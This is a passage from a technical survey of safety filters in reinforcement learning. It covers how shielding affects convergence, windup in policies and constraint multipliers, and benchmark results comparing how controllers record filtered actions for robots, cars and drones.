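They trained SAC behind two filters, both of which use a fallback policy learned in advance. The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate to decide whether a proposed action is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action if the car stops without a violation. For comparison, they trained ordinary SAC, ending each episode at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. They trained each method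 five times. The violation counts below cover the first 100,000 steps of Goal and 150,000 steps of Circle.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | 0 | 0 | about equal to ordinary SAC or better | highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | nearly the same as with the rollout-based filter | similar to ordinary SAC |
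| Ordinary SAC | second most | most | similar to the filtered policies | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most | second most | much lower, but caught up with longer training | very little, later similar to ordinary SAC |

The theorem does not explain why the rollout-based filter got the highest return in Circle. Ordinary SAC could in principle have learned the same driving, so its best possible return is at least as high. The filtered policy must therefore have come closer to its optimum during training. A plausible reason, according to Oh and colleagues, is that trying to drive faster often leads to crashes, and the filter removes these unproductive attempts. The effect was smaller in Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

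Neither filter is known to be perfect. Exact methods for computing the largest safe set become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations have 40 dimensions in Circle and 72 in Goal. The rollout-based filter is safe because a stopped car stays safe, but it may block an action that a better fallback policy could have recovered from. The team tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best results, so its performance looks somewhat better than an untuned filter's would.

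*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, because the best safe return is known and the reward favours unsafe positions. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. The best safe controller has a return of −219.37, and PPO trained behind an exact filter reached −219.40.

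Hunt and colleagues trained PPO on four image-based tasks, with and without the guard. In a cruise-control task, the guard raised the median final reward from 529 to 967 and cut unsafe actions during training from 13,983 to zero. In the other three tasks, it left the reward almost unchanged and cut unsafe actions to zero from between 3,733 and 7,500 per task.

### Filters that are too cautious

If a filter blocks some safe actions, training can at best find the optimal policy among those the filter still allows. In the car example, a filter that also replaced coasting with braking would lower the best value training could reach from 5 to 2.

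Zhang and colleagues measured such a loss on the moving point when they replaced the exact filter with one based on a simplified model that omits the acceleration limit. At a cautious setting, the return fell from −219.40 to −241.39, and 0.05% of the runs that could have stayed safe failed. A more permissive setting of the same filter raised the return to −187.46, but every run was unsafe.

A perfect filter may not exist if the safety rule tolerates a small probability of failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves this with a simple counterexample. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two corridors, each with a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the rule allows a crash probability of at most 0.5. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts meets the rule, but a policy that takes both always crashes. In the left corridor, the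 filter cannot observe what the policy would have done in the right one, so it has to block a policy that meets the rule or risk allowing one that breaks it. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring a failure probability of zero.

### Hidden filter memory

The proof also requires that the same proposal in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. This fails if the filter has a memory that the policy cannot observe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Suppose the policy observes that the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, and proposes closing the valve. The filter closes the valve if it opened three seconds ago, but keeps it open if it opened one second ago.

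A rate limit has the same effect. If a command can change by at most 0.2 per step, the limit reduces a proposed action of 0.8 to 0.2 when the last executed action was 0, but leaves it unchanged when that action was 0.7.

Such a memory can lower the return as well as complicate the proof. Suppose a robot covers 3 metres per step when sprinting and 1 metre when walking. For two steps after each sprint, the filter replaces any proposed sprint with standing still so that the motors can cool. The policy observes neither the motors' temperature nor the time since the last sprint.

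| Policy | Average metres per step |
|---|---|
| Always walks | 1 |
| Always proposes sprinting | 1 |
| Proposes sprinting at random, 37% of the time | 1.27 |
| Observes the cooldown, sprints when possible and otherwise walks | 1.67 |

The third policy is the best that a robot without memory can do. The average result of proposing a sprint also depends on how often the policy proposes one, because frequent sprinting makes the motors more likely to be still cooling. A learner that stores proposals therefore has no fixed value to estimate for sprinting.

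The filter has made the environment partially observable, meaning that the policy's observations leave out part of the state. Adding the filter's internal state to the observations, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, is one remedy. The robot could also remember its last two executed actions and sprint whenever neither was a sprint. Remembering its last two proposed actions would not be enough, because if both were sprints, the filter may have allowed the first, the second or neither.

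### Filters that change or make mistakes

If the filter changes during training, old experience becomes misleading. The filter may now allow an action it once blocked, but the stored outcome still comes from the substitute action. The convergence claim therefore applies only to a fixed filter. This limit matters most for off-policy methods such as SAC, which reuse old experience, and less for PPO, which discards each batch after a few updates.

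Zhang and colleagues train a neural filter and a PPO policy at the same time, holding the filter fixed during each policy update. On the moving point, the jointly trained policy had a return of −220.64, compared with −221.09 for a new policy trained behind the finished filter. On a version of the Circle task, the returns were 19.20 and 18.46, respectively. In these tasks, training the policy while the filter was still changing did little harm to its return.

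Errors in a learned filter can have much worse effects, because training rewards a policy for finding unsafe actions that the filter lets through. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum weight on safety in the filter's training to a quarter, the policy on the moving point reached a return of −208.23, higher than the best safe return, by leaving the safe region in nearly every run. With the same cut in the Circle task, 95% of runs stayed safe and the return hardly changed, probably because the task offers little reward for crossing the wall. Zhang and colleagues note that their optimality result does not guarantee anything about the controller they deploy, since its filter is only approximate.

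### Removing the filter

The optimality claim applies to the policy and filter together, so a policy that always proposes accelerating can be optimal only while the filter stays in place. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions even if training penalizes them, so the shield must stay on after training. The theorem therefore does not rule out a policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions indefinitely and depends on the filter to correct them.

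### Why filters can still hinder learning

Many researchers have reported that filters interfere with learning or limit final performance. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that filters inevitably limit performance. Their theorem assumes that the policy trains on the consequences of the filtered actions, but some of the evidence that filters limit performance concerns situations outside the theorem. For example, Gros and colleagues, whom they cite, warn that projection is generally suboptimal if the learning method disregards it. In the Circle task, Zhang and colleagues obtained a return of 19.20 when the policy trained through the filter and 8.96 when it did not.

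The theorem guarantees that the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe one, but other reports concern algorithms that can learn slowly or stop before reaching it. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor whose best action in a given state was safe. They trained a critic behind a projection filter, then used it to improve a deterministic policy for 50 steps. Because of action aliasing, the proposals never reached the safe set, and the filter kept executing a worse action on the safe set's boundary.

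Chattering can likewise be a temporary failure or part of an optimal policy. If repeated interventions waste time and the reward reflects this, the best filtered policy will avoid them, although training may take a long time to find it. If the interventions don't reduce the reward, an optimal policy can chatter forever. Oh and colleagues leave open how fast training converges behind a filter.

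## Windup in policies with memory and in the training process

An integrator winds up because its stored value does not fade and it keeps adding to that value while the actuator is at its limit. Some parts of a learned policy, and of the software that trains it, could do the same.

### Policies without memory

A policy without memory cannot wind up while it runs, because in a given state it proposes the same action whether the filter has been active for 5 steps or 500. Windup can still occur in the equipment around it, for example if the policy sets a target speed and a PI controller controls the throttle.

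Some designers give a learned policy an integrator because without one it tends to settle slightly off target. In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022), the policy has two outputs. The software applies one directly and adds the other to a running sum, which it also applies. When it clips the total of the direct output and the sum, it also reduces the sum, much as back-calculation does. *Advanced control based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) puts an anti-windup integrator alongside a recurrent network that controls an engine's electronic throttle, and accounts for the integrator's limits when training the network. The PI policy that Lawrence and colleagues trained takes the summed difference between executed and proposed actions as an input.

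In these designs, the engineers know where the integrator is and can correct it by the usual methods. It is harder to tell what happens when training determines what the memory holds.

### Past actions as an input

Robot policies often receive their own previous action as an input. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists 235 observation values for several four-legged robots, 12 of which are the previous action, one for each joint. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) gives its policy a history of several steps. Its software also smooths the policy's joint commands and clips them near the joints' limits, so the commands the policy outputs can differ from those that reach the motors, and a history could contain either.

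The choice can matter even if the network has no memory of its own, because feeding its output back in creates one. Suppose a policy has learned the rule

a(k) = a(k−1) + 0.5 · e(k),

where e is the error. This is an integral controller in different notation. As in the earlier example, let the limit be 1 and let the error stay at 1 for a while, then turn to −0.5. The table gives the number of steps before the proposal is back within the limit. In the third column, the rule keeps only 80% of the previous action.

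| Steps with the error at 1 | Proposed action fed back | Proposed action fed back, 80% kept | Executed action fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 36 | 3 | 1 |

Windup can occur even if the policy remembers only its last proposed action, because each proposal builds on the one before it. If the policy receives executed actions instead, the excess cannot carry over to the next step. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends this feedback for controllers that compute each command from earlier ones, again calculating the executed actions from a model of the actuator's limits instead of measuring them.

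A recurrent network can store an excess internally. At each step, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, multiplies each stored number by a factor between 0 and 1. After 100 steps, almost nothing is left if the factor is 0.9, but about 90% is left if it is 0.999, so the network can add up errors almost as an integrator does.

Control theory gives a reason to expect training to produce such memories. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a classical result that a feedback loop can cancel a disturbance exactly, despite small errors in the assumed plant, only if the loop contains a model that can generate the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, that model is an integrator. A policy that holds a car exactly at its set speed on hills of unknown slope must therefore have learned something very close to an integrator.

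A policy that trains behind a fixed limit could also learn to avoid windup. Slow recovery lowers its reward, and a network that receives its own proposals as input can learn to treat any proposal above 1 as 1. It could not learn this if engineers added the limit after training, or if the filter's decisions depended on information the policy did not have.

### Few direct tests

Few studies directly compare proposed and executed actions as inputs. *TriFinger* (2020), which describes a robot for learning dexterity, distinguishes the desired action from the applied one and notes that users can either ignore the applied action or add it to the observations.

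*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a preliminary result that is the closest thing to a test. A filter smoothed the policy's output during training. When the policy's inputs did not include the matching history, learning could fail completely, probably because the next state then depended on a filter memory that the policy could not observe. Adding the history helped on simple tasks but not on a drone, perhaps because the extra inputs made an already complex problem harder. This supports giving a policy the filter's state, but it does not show that errors accumulated. A smoothing filter also alters nearly every action, whereas a safety filter may alter few.

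In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a four-legged robot to navigate with a safety filter that gradually moves the executed command toward the proposed one, so the filter's next output depends on the command being executed. The policy's observations include a history of commands, which could supply this part of the filter's state. The main ablations vary how the gradient passes through the filter and whether the reward penalises corrections, so they do not show how much the command history contributes.

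### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Memory can also mislead a policy that uses past actions to infer something about its situation. A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Engineers can train one on records of an expert's actions and their outcomes, then let it act by sampling the action it predicts the expert would take next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail.

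In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the training records contains the prize. The model lacks this information and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

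To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a), which says nothing about the hidden facts that would have guided an expert. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome, the two calculations are

- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The mistake is the extra factor P(a | θ), which enters again with every action. A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other, by 6. A round without a payout should divide those odds by 3, so together the two updates double the odds after each failure. Ten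 failures in a row on one machine would raise the model's belief that it is the best from 20% to 99.6%, when it should have fallen almost to zero.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run where the model treated its actions as evidence, it played the same inferior machine 19 times and won only five times. In another, it mostly played a different inferior machine. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. The problem disappears if the expert had no hidden information, and it is small if the model's observations reveal what the expert knew. For example, a driving policy that sees the same obstacle as the driver it imitates can infer little from its own steering.

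Ortega and colleagues did not study filters, so applying their result to altered actions is an inference. Suppose the model correctly treats its actions as interventions, but its history records the actions it proposed rather than the ones executed. If a filter plays machine 1 whenever the model proposes machine 3, each payout from machine 1 will count in favour of machine 3. The factor P(o | θ, a) is wrong because a is not the action that produced the outcome.

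Recording the executed action fixes this, but a model that treats actions as evidence could then mistake the filter's choices for an expert's. If a filter forced machine 2 in every round, the odds on machine 2 would at least double each time, no matter how badly it paid. After the filter was removed, the model would keep choosing machine 2, and its own choices would keep raising the odds. An integrator's accumulated error, by contrast, starts to shrink as soon as the error changes sign.

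Such a policy therefore needs information about who chose the action as well as which action was executed. When a human brakes for a pedestrian outside the camera's view, the braking is evidence of something the policy cannot observe, and the policy should learn from it. A failsafe controller's actions provide no such evidence if the controller has no more information than the policy does. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as entirely different symbols, and a designer could mark a filter's substitutions in a similar way. In their training method, the model acts on its own choices while an expert shows what the right action would have been, so an expert must be available during training. Getting the same result from a fixed set of demonstrations was an open problem.

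### Windup of the policy mean

A policy's parameters are another kind of memory, and they persist after an episode ends. As in the earlier drift example, clipping during training can let the mean of a policy's proposals move past the limit. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) call this "action windup" in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*. They are concerned that once almost no proposals fall within the limits, the policy has in effect stopped exploring.

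Their correction adds a penalty to PPO's loss. With actions scaled to run from −1 to 1, it is

c · max(|μ| − 0.9, 0)²,

summed over the components of the action, where μ is the mean proposal. The software doubles the weight c when the average penalty term is well above a target and halves it when the term is well below. If the penalty began at exactly 1 and training adjusted a single mean directly, each update would change the mean in proportion to

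g + 2c · (sat(μ) − μ),

where g is the ordinary policy gradient. This has the same form as back-calculation, with g in place of the error term and 2c in place of 1/Tt. The correction needs to know the limits, but not which action the environment executed at each step.

Williams and colleagues tested it on a simulated space shuttle gliding back from orbit. The shuttle had to travel as far in latitude as possible without overheating and arrive at a set altitude, speed and angle. The policy chose how fast the flight angles should change over the next 2 to 30 seconds, and a conventional controller carried out the plan. After training, they ran each policy from 1,000 random starting points and one standard one.

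| | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 34.67 | 28.65 |
| Missed end conditions, out of 1,000 | 0 | 7 |
| Latitude reached from the standard start | 29.96° | 24.72° |

A conventional trajectory optimiser reached 32.19° from the standard start. Williams and colleagues report that without the correction, the mean moved past the limit in several parts of the flight and never returned.

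The 1,000 starting points test the finished policies thoroughly, but the comparison appears to use only one training run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. The comparison also does not show that hiding the clip caused the harm, because the mean can drift even when the gradient is exact, and neither policy was trained with access to the executed actions.

Squashing the output smoothly into the allowed range doesn't prevent the problem. Many policies do this with tanh, whose slope is below 0.001 for inputs beyond about 4.1, so the gradient nearly vanishes there. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes how large learning steps or abrupt exploration can push the inputs to tanh into this flat region in a flight controller that keeps learning in the air. The policy then continues to issue aggressive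 commands even as the tracking error shrinks, which closely resembles the cruise control that kept the throttle open after the car had regained its speed. Penalising abrupt changes between successive actions kept the inputs out of the flat region.

### Windup of a constraint multiplier

The training process can also contain a literal integrator. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while keeping the average cost of unsafe behaviour within a budget. A common method subtracts the cost, times a multiplier λ, from the reward, raising λ when the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under.

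Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, adjust λ with a PID controller. If e is the average cost in the latest batch minus the budget, and I is the running sum of e, the new multiplier is

λ + 0.2 · e + 0.02 · I + 0.05 · (change in e),

clipped to between 0 and 50. If the multiplier would pass one of these limits and the error pushes it further out, the software leaves I unchanged. This is the safer version of conditional integration.

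Windup at the lower limit would make training slow to react to danger. Suppose the cost stays 0.5 below the budget for 100 updates and then rises to 1 above it. Without the freeze, I has fallen to −50, so λ stays at zero for another 40 updates and the cost has no effect on training during that time. If the cost had stayed below the budget for 200 updates instead, the delay would be 90 updates. With the freeze, λ rises at the first update with the higher cost. λ was at the lower limit for most of training, as it was positive in only 14.2% of updates on average across the main runs.

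Hou and colleagues prove that the integral cannot grow while the multiplier is at a limit and the error would push it past that limit. This follows almost directly from the rule, which forbids such growth. They point out that the proof does not show that the multiplier or the policy converges.

Hou and colleagues also trained versions without the freeze on three tasks, five times each. On a button-pressing task, the average cost in the worst of 20 test episodes was 0.67 without the freeze and 0.41 with it, but it barely changed on the other two tasks. The standard deviations between runs were 0.33 with the freeze and 0.17 without it, so the results overlap, and they do not claim a significant effect. On one of the other tasks, the version without the freeze earned more reward on average.

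The same software computes and clips the multiplier, so the clipping is not hidden from this controller. A safety filter could still cause the windup. While the filter prevents violations, the measured cost stays under budget and an unfrozen integral keeps falling. If an engineer then removed the filter and continued training, the multiplier would respond slowly to new violations, and the delay would grow with the time the filter had been in place. This is also an inference, but it would be easy to test.

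### How far the analogy holds

The multiplier is the closest match to classical windup. It has a real integrator, the delay grows with the time spent at the limit, and a standard correction removes the delay. Whether the correction produces better policies is much less certain.

The policy mean can also drift past its limit, but in the earlier example the drift slows over time, whereas an integrator with a constant error keeps growing at the same rate.

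Windup is plausible in policies that remember their past actions, but it is largely untested. It follows mathematically if a policy has learned to integrate and receives its own proposed actions as input, but how often trained networks behave this way is unknown.

The analogy is weakest for the remedy. A PI controller needs only the executed action to keep its memory correct. But if a policy-gradient method scores the executed action as if the policy had proposed it, the gradient becomes biased, and a sequence model that receives the executed action can still infer the wrong cause for it.

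## Experiments that vary what the learner is told

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four training records. They kept the filter in place throughout and changed only what the algorithm stored after an intervention, so any difference between the resulting policies beyond chance comes from the record. The algorithm stored either the proposed action alone, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both actions.

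### Four records and five algorithms

The two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. The team trained five algorithms ten times each: SAC, TD3 (an off-policy method that trains a deterministic policy), DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and a continuous and a discrete version of PPO. They also measured the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the filter changed the action.

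The table gives the average reward on the quadrotor task after training, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better. "Replacement" here means the filter drew a safe action at random.

| Filter and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, proposed | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.09 (12%) |
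| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.06 (0%) |
| Projection, both | −0.39 (57%) | −0.35 (16%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.20 (49%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Replacement, proposed | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.06 (0%) |
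| Replacement, executed | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.07 (1%) |
| Replacement, both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) | −0.07 (0%) |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves, averaged over all five algorithms, that storing the executed action helped with projection and hurt with replacement. They attribute this to replacement moving the action further, which makes the policy less likely to have produced the stored action itself. Suppose a policy proposes steering commands with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and only commands up to 0.3 are safe. Projection executes 0.3, which is half a standard deviation from the mean. A random replacement might be −0.7, which is 5.5 standard deviations away. If both actions turned out equally well, a policy-gradient method that computed its update from the executed action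 would move the mean 11 times as far for the random replacement.

The results after training suggest that the algorithm matters more than the filter. For the three off-policy algorithms, switching from proposed to executed actions raised the average reward from −0.18 to −0.15 with projection and left it at about −0.13 with replacement. For the two versions of PPO, the same switch lowered the reward from about −0.33 to −0.44 with projection and from −0.26 to about −0.43 with replacement. PPO is on-policy, so training on executed actions impairs its learning with either filter. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing executed actions only with off-policy methods.

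The pendulum results also count against distance as the whole explanation. Most combinations of filter, record and algorithm solved this task with almost no interventions. The worst exception was continuous PPO that stored executed actions under projection, the filter that moves actions the least. It had a reward of −1.14 and an intervention rate of 76%, compared with −0.06 and no interventions when it stored proposed actions. With random replacement and executed actions, its reward was −0.13.

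### Penalties and the choice of filter

The penalty gave the best average reward and the lowest intervention rate of the four records, although it was only a constant amount per intervention. Its effect was clearest when the filter switched to a failsafe controller instead of choosing a random action. On the quadrotor, the penalty reduced the intervention rate from 41% to 1% for discrete PPO, from 27% to 8% for continuous PPO and from 17% to 4% for SAC, but TD3 stayed at 5%. Continuous PPO's reward fell from −0.27 to −0.31 despite the fewer interventions.

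Without a penalty, policies behind the projection filter triggered it far more often than policies behind the random-replacement filter triggered theirs. One likely reason is that a random substitute is often a poor action, so an unsafe proposal lowers reward even without a penalty. Projection executes an action close to the proposed one. That action may be nearly as good as the best safe action, so the policy has less to gain from changing its proposal.

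Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable control barrier function or predictive filter. Besides the higher intervention rates, they found it harder to implement. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the software still needed a fallback. Projection also puts the system at the edge of the safe set, which often leaves only a small range of safe actions on the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, that range can become very small. This effect accumulates in the drone's physical state, not in the policy or its training. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the safe set instead, and letting training determine the distance.

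### Training with and without access to the filter

Markgraf and colleagues studied only projection and compared their two designs. In the first, the filter is part of the environment and hidden from the training algorithm. In the second, it is part of the policy, where the algorithm can use it.

The experiments used four tasks, two of which were again a pendulum and a quadrotor. In the third, a point-like robot had to reach a goal in a space with three obstacles, at least one of them in its direct path. In the fourth, the policy controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature steady at a low electricity cost. Each version had seven training runs, and the penalty weights tested were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

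The table shows the average return for TD3, with the number of interventions per episode in brackets. For versions with a penalty or an added loss, it shows the best result over all the weights, so those results are somewhat optimistic. The added loss is either the per-sample loss or the penalty critic, whichever did better.

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with added loss |
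|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −10.5 (4) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −12.6 (12) |

Without an added loss, giving the algorithm access to the filter made the results worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of these training runs never converged. This fits the theory that action aliasing does more damage when the filter is inside the policy. Both added losses largely fixed the problem. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or outperformed the penalty used with the filter in the environment.

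Which loss worked better depended on the task. The penalty critic worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where safe actions and good actions mostly coincide, because it can move proposals well inside the safe set. The per-sample loss moves proposals only as far as the boundary. It gave the higher return in the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to an obstacle, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary.

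Access to the filter also slowed training, which took about 4 times as long on the navigation task, 6 times on the pendulum and 12 times on the other two. Most of the extra time went into computing how the executed action changes with the proposed one. This was fastest on the navigation task because the filter only had to check whether an action lay in a known set of safe actions. On the other tasks, it had to check that every state the action might lead to was safe.

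For A2C, the choice made no difference to the results, as the paper's proof predicts. On the pendulum, for example, both designs had a return of −177.1 and 170 interventions per episode.

### When a penalty makes things worse

Markgraf and colleagues' full results include several cases in which a penalty lowered the return. On the pendulum, TD3 with the filter in the environment finished training with almost no interventions even without a penalty, so adding one could hardly reduce them further. With a penalty weight of 2, the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building task, the penalty cut TD3's interventions from 17 per episode to zero at the two highest weights, but every weight lowered the return. A policy that never triggers the filter may be staying too far from the limit.

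In the navigation task, a penalty could even increase the number of interventions:

| Penalty weight | A2C return | A2C interventions | TD3 return | TD3 interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −19.5 | 57 | −34.2 | 84 |
| 0.1 | −22.0 | 66 | −34.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | −41.3 | 97 | −32.7 | 80 |
| 1 | −50.2 | 100 | −39.1 | 94 |
| 2 | −56.1 | 100 | −48.1 | 97 |

Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor returns to the difficulty of weighing safety against the task, and note that A2C was already doing well without help. This does not explain why interventions became more frequent. They may have increased because the penalty depends on the squared size of each correction. A hundred corrections of 0.1 incur the same total penalty as a single correction of 1, so a policy can reduce its total penalty while triggering the filter more often. The published counts do not include the sizes of the corrections,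 so they do not show whether this happened.

Whether a penalty hurts depends on the algorithm as well as the task. In the building task, the same penalty that lowered TD3's return slightly raised A2C's, from −14.1 to −13.4 at a weight of 2, while interventions fell from 17 to 2. Different algorithms therefore need different weights on the same task and filter, and a single fixed weight can make a penalty look useful in one study and harmful in another. The constant penalty in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark was one such fixed weight.

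### Executed actions without the filter's gradient

Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots whose joint commands had to stay within limits, such as a limit on total power. They trained each algorithm ten times under each limit. Some versions of TD3 trained the critic on the action after it was projected to fit the limits, and others trained it on the action before projection.

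| Robot and limit on its commands | Executed | Executed, with penalty | Proposed | Proposed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, limit on overall size | −4.7 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| Arm, limit on total power | 17.4 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Half-cheetah, limit on total power | 6,062 | 6,759 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Hopper, limits on power and torque | 987 | 2,245 | 3,179 | 3,261 |
| Walker, limit on power | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,460 | 4,898 |
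| Walker, limits on power and torque | 856 | 931 | 3,959 | 4,102 |

Storing the executed action was sometimes disastrous, even though the record was accurate and TD3 is an off-policy algorithm. The critic was trained only on actions within the limits, but the policy was still updated using the critic's gradient at the action the policy proposed. When that action was outside the limits, the critic's estimate was an extrapolation that no data could correct, because the filter never let such an action through. Storing the proposed action at least gives the critic data at the point where the policy update evaluates it.

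Kasaura and colleagues note that earlier papers used the executed-action version as a baseline, which would make the methods compared with it look better than they are. They recommend SAC with proposed actions, with or without a penalty, as a first choice because it ranked among the top three in most conditions and needed little extra computation.

This conflicts with Krasowski and colleagues' results, in which TD3 did slightly better with executed actions than with proposed ones. Both studies used TD3 and the same type of filter, and Krasowski and colleagues apparently also left the filter out of the policy's update. The results most likely differ because of how tightly the limits restricted the actions. For the arm in the first row of the table, the allowed commands form a disc that covers only about 4% of the full range, so an untrained policy mostly proposes actions the critic was not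 trained on. On the quadrotor, the filter changed only about a quarter of TD3's actions by the end of training, so the critic had been trained on a much larger share of the actions the policy proposed. Kasaura and colleagues did not report intervention rates, which would have helped to test this explanation.

Recent methods that store executed actions often supply the missing gradient by differentiating through the filter. Cinun and Hu train their critics on the executed action and pass the policy's gradient back through the filter, so the policy update uses the critic's estimates only for actions the critic has data on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* also differentiates through its filter, but stores both the proposed and executed actions.

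Kasaura and colleagues also tested this approach. With small training batches, neither placement of the filter was clearly better, whereas Markgraf and colleagues found that the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three of four tasks. In Kasaura and colleagues' tests, TD3 scored 7,053 on the half-cheetah with the filter in the policy and 5,826 with it in the environment. On one walker task the scores were 2,837 and 3,409, respectively, and on the hopper they were nearly equal. Both studies used TD3 and projection, which again suggests that the difference in results comes from the tasks. Kasaura and colleagues' limits cap the robot's effort at each moment. Most of Markgraf and colleagues' filters must also keep the system in states from which it can stay safe, and on the quadrotor this meant correcting nearly every action.

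### Whether interventions become rarer

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot policies behind learned filters, predicts that a policy will learn to cooperate with its filter and avoid unnecessary overrides if the same filter is present in training and deployment. The results above support this only where an override lowers the reward. Without a penalty, A2C ended training on the quadrotor task with 199.9 interventions per episode, apparently one on every step, so its intervention rate cannot have fallen much during training. TD3 on the pendulum ended with one intervention in a hundred episodes, so its rate must have fallen or been low from the start.

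Action aliasing, which affects both designs, is a more likely cause of a high rate than the algorithm not being told about the filter. If withholding that information had taught these policies to push against the limit, they should have triggered the filter more often when the algorithm had no access to it. TD3 policies triggered it less often in that case on three tasks, and on the navigation task the counts were almost equal (84 and 82). For A2C, the counts were identical.

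A penalty can make interventions rarer if its weight suits the task. In Markgraf and colleagues' training curves for the penalty critic, every weight reduced interventions on the pendulum and in the building task, but only the higher weights did so on the quadrotor. On the quadrotor, TD3 triggered the filter 193 times per episode at a weight of 0.1 and 135 times at a weight of 2.

None of the three benchmarks reports how far the proposals went past the limit, so their results cannot show whether the proposals drifted steadily outward, as the worked example with clipping predicts. Kasaura and colleagues' setup would have hidden much of this drift, because their software squashed most of the policies' outputs into a fixed range before projecting them. It did this to keep the solver from failing on distant points.

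Unsafe proposals may also make the filter worse if the filter is being trained. When Zhang and colleagues left the filter out of the policy's training, safety fell slightly. They suggest that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data and made it harder to train a good filter.

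## Experiments that add or remove the filter after training

The benchmarks in the last section tested each policy behind the filter it had trained with. If engineers add or remove the filter after training, the policy runs in a different system from the one it trained in, and it usually gets no further training to correct for the difference.

### Why errors can accumulate in use

Suppose a policy has learned to keep a car in the middle of a road. A newly added filter changes one steering command, and the car ends up nearer the edge than it ever was in training. The policy may steer badly there, which takes the car further from familiar states and may trigger the filter again. This error accumulates in the car's position, so it can affect even a policy without memory. Telling the policy about the change would not help, because it was never trained for that position.

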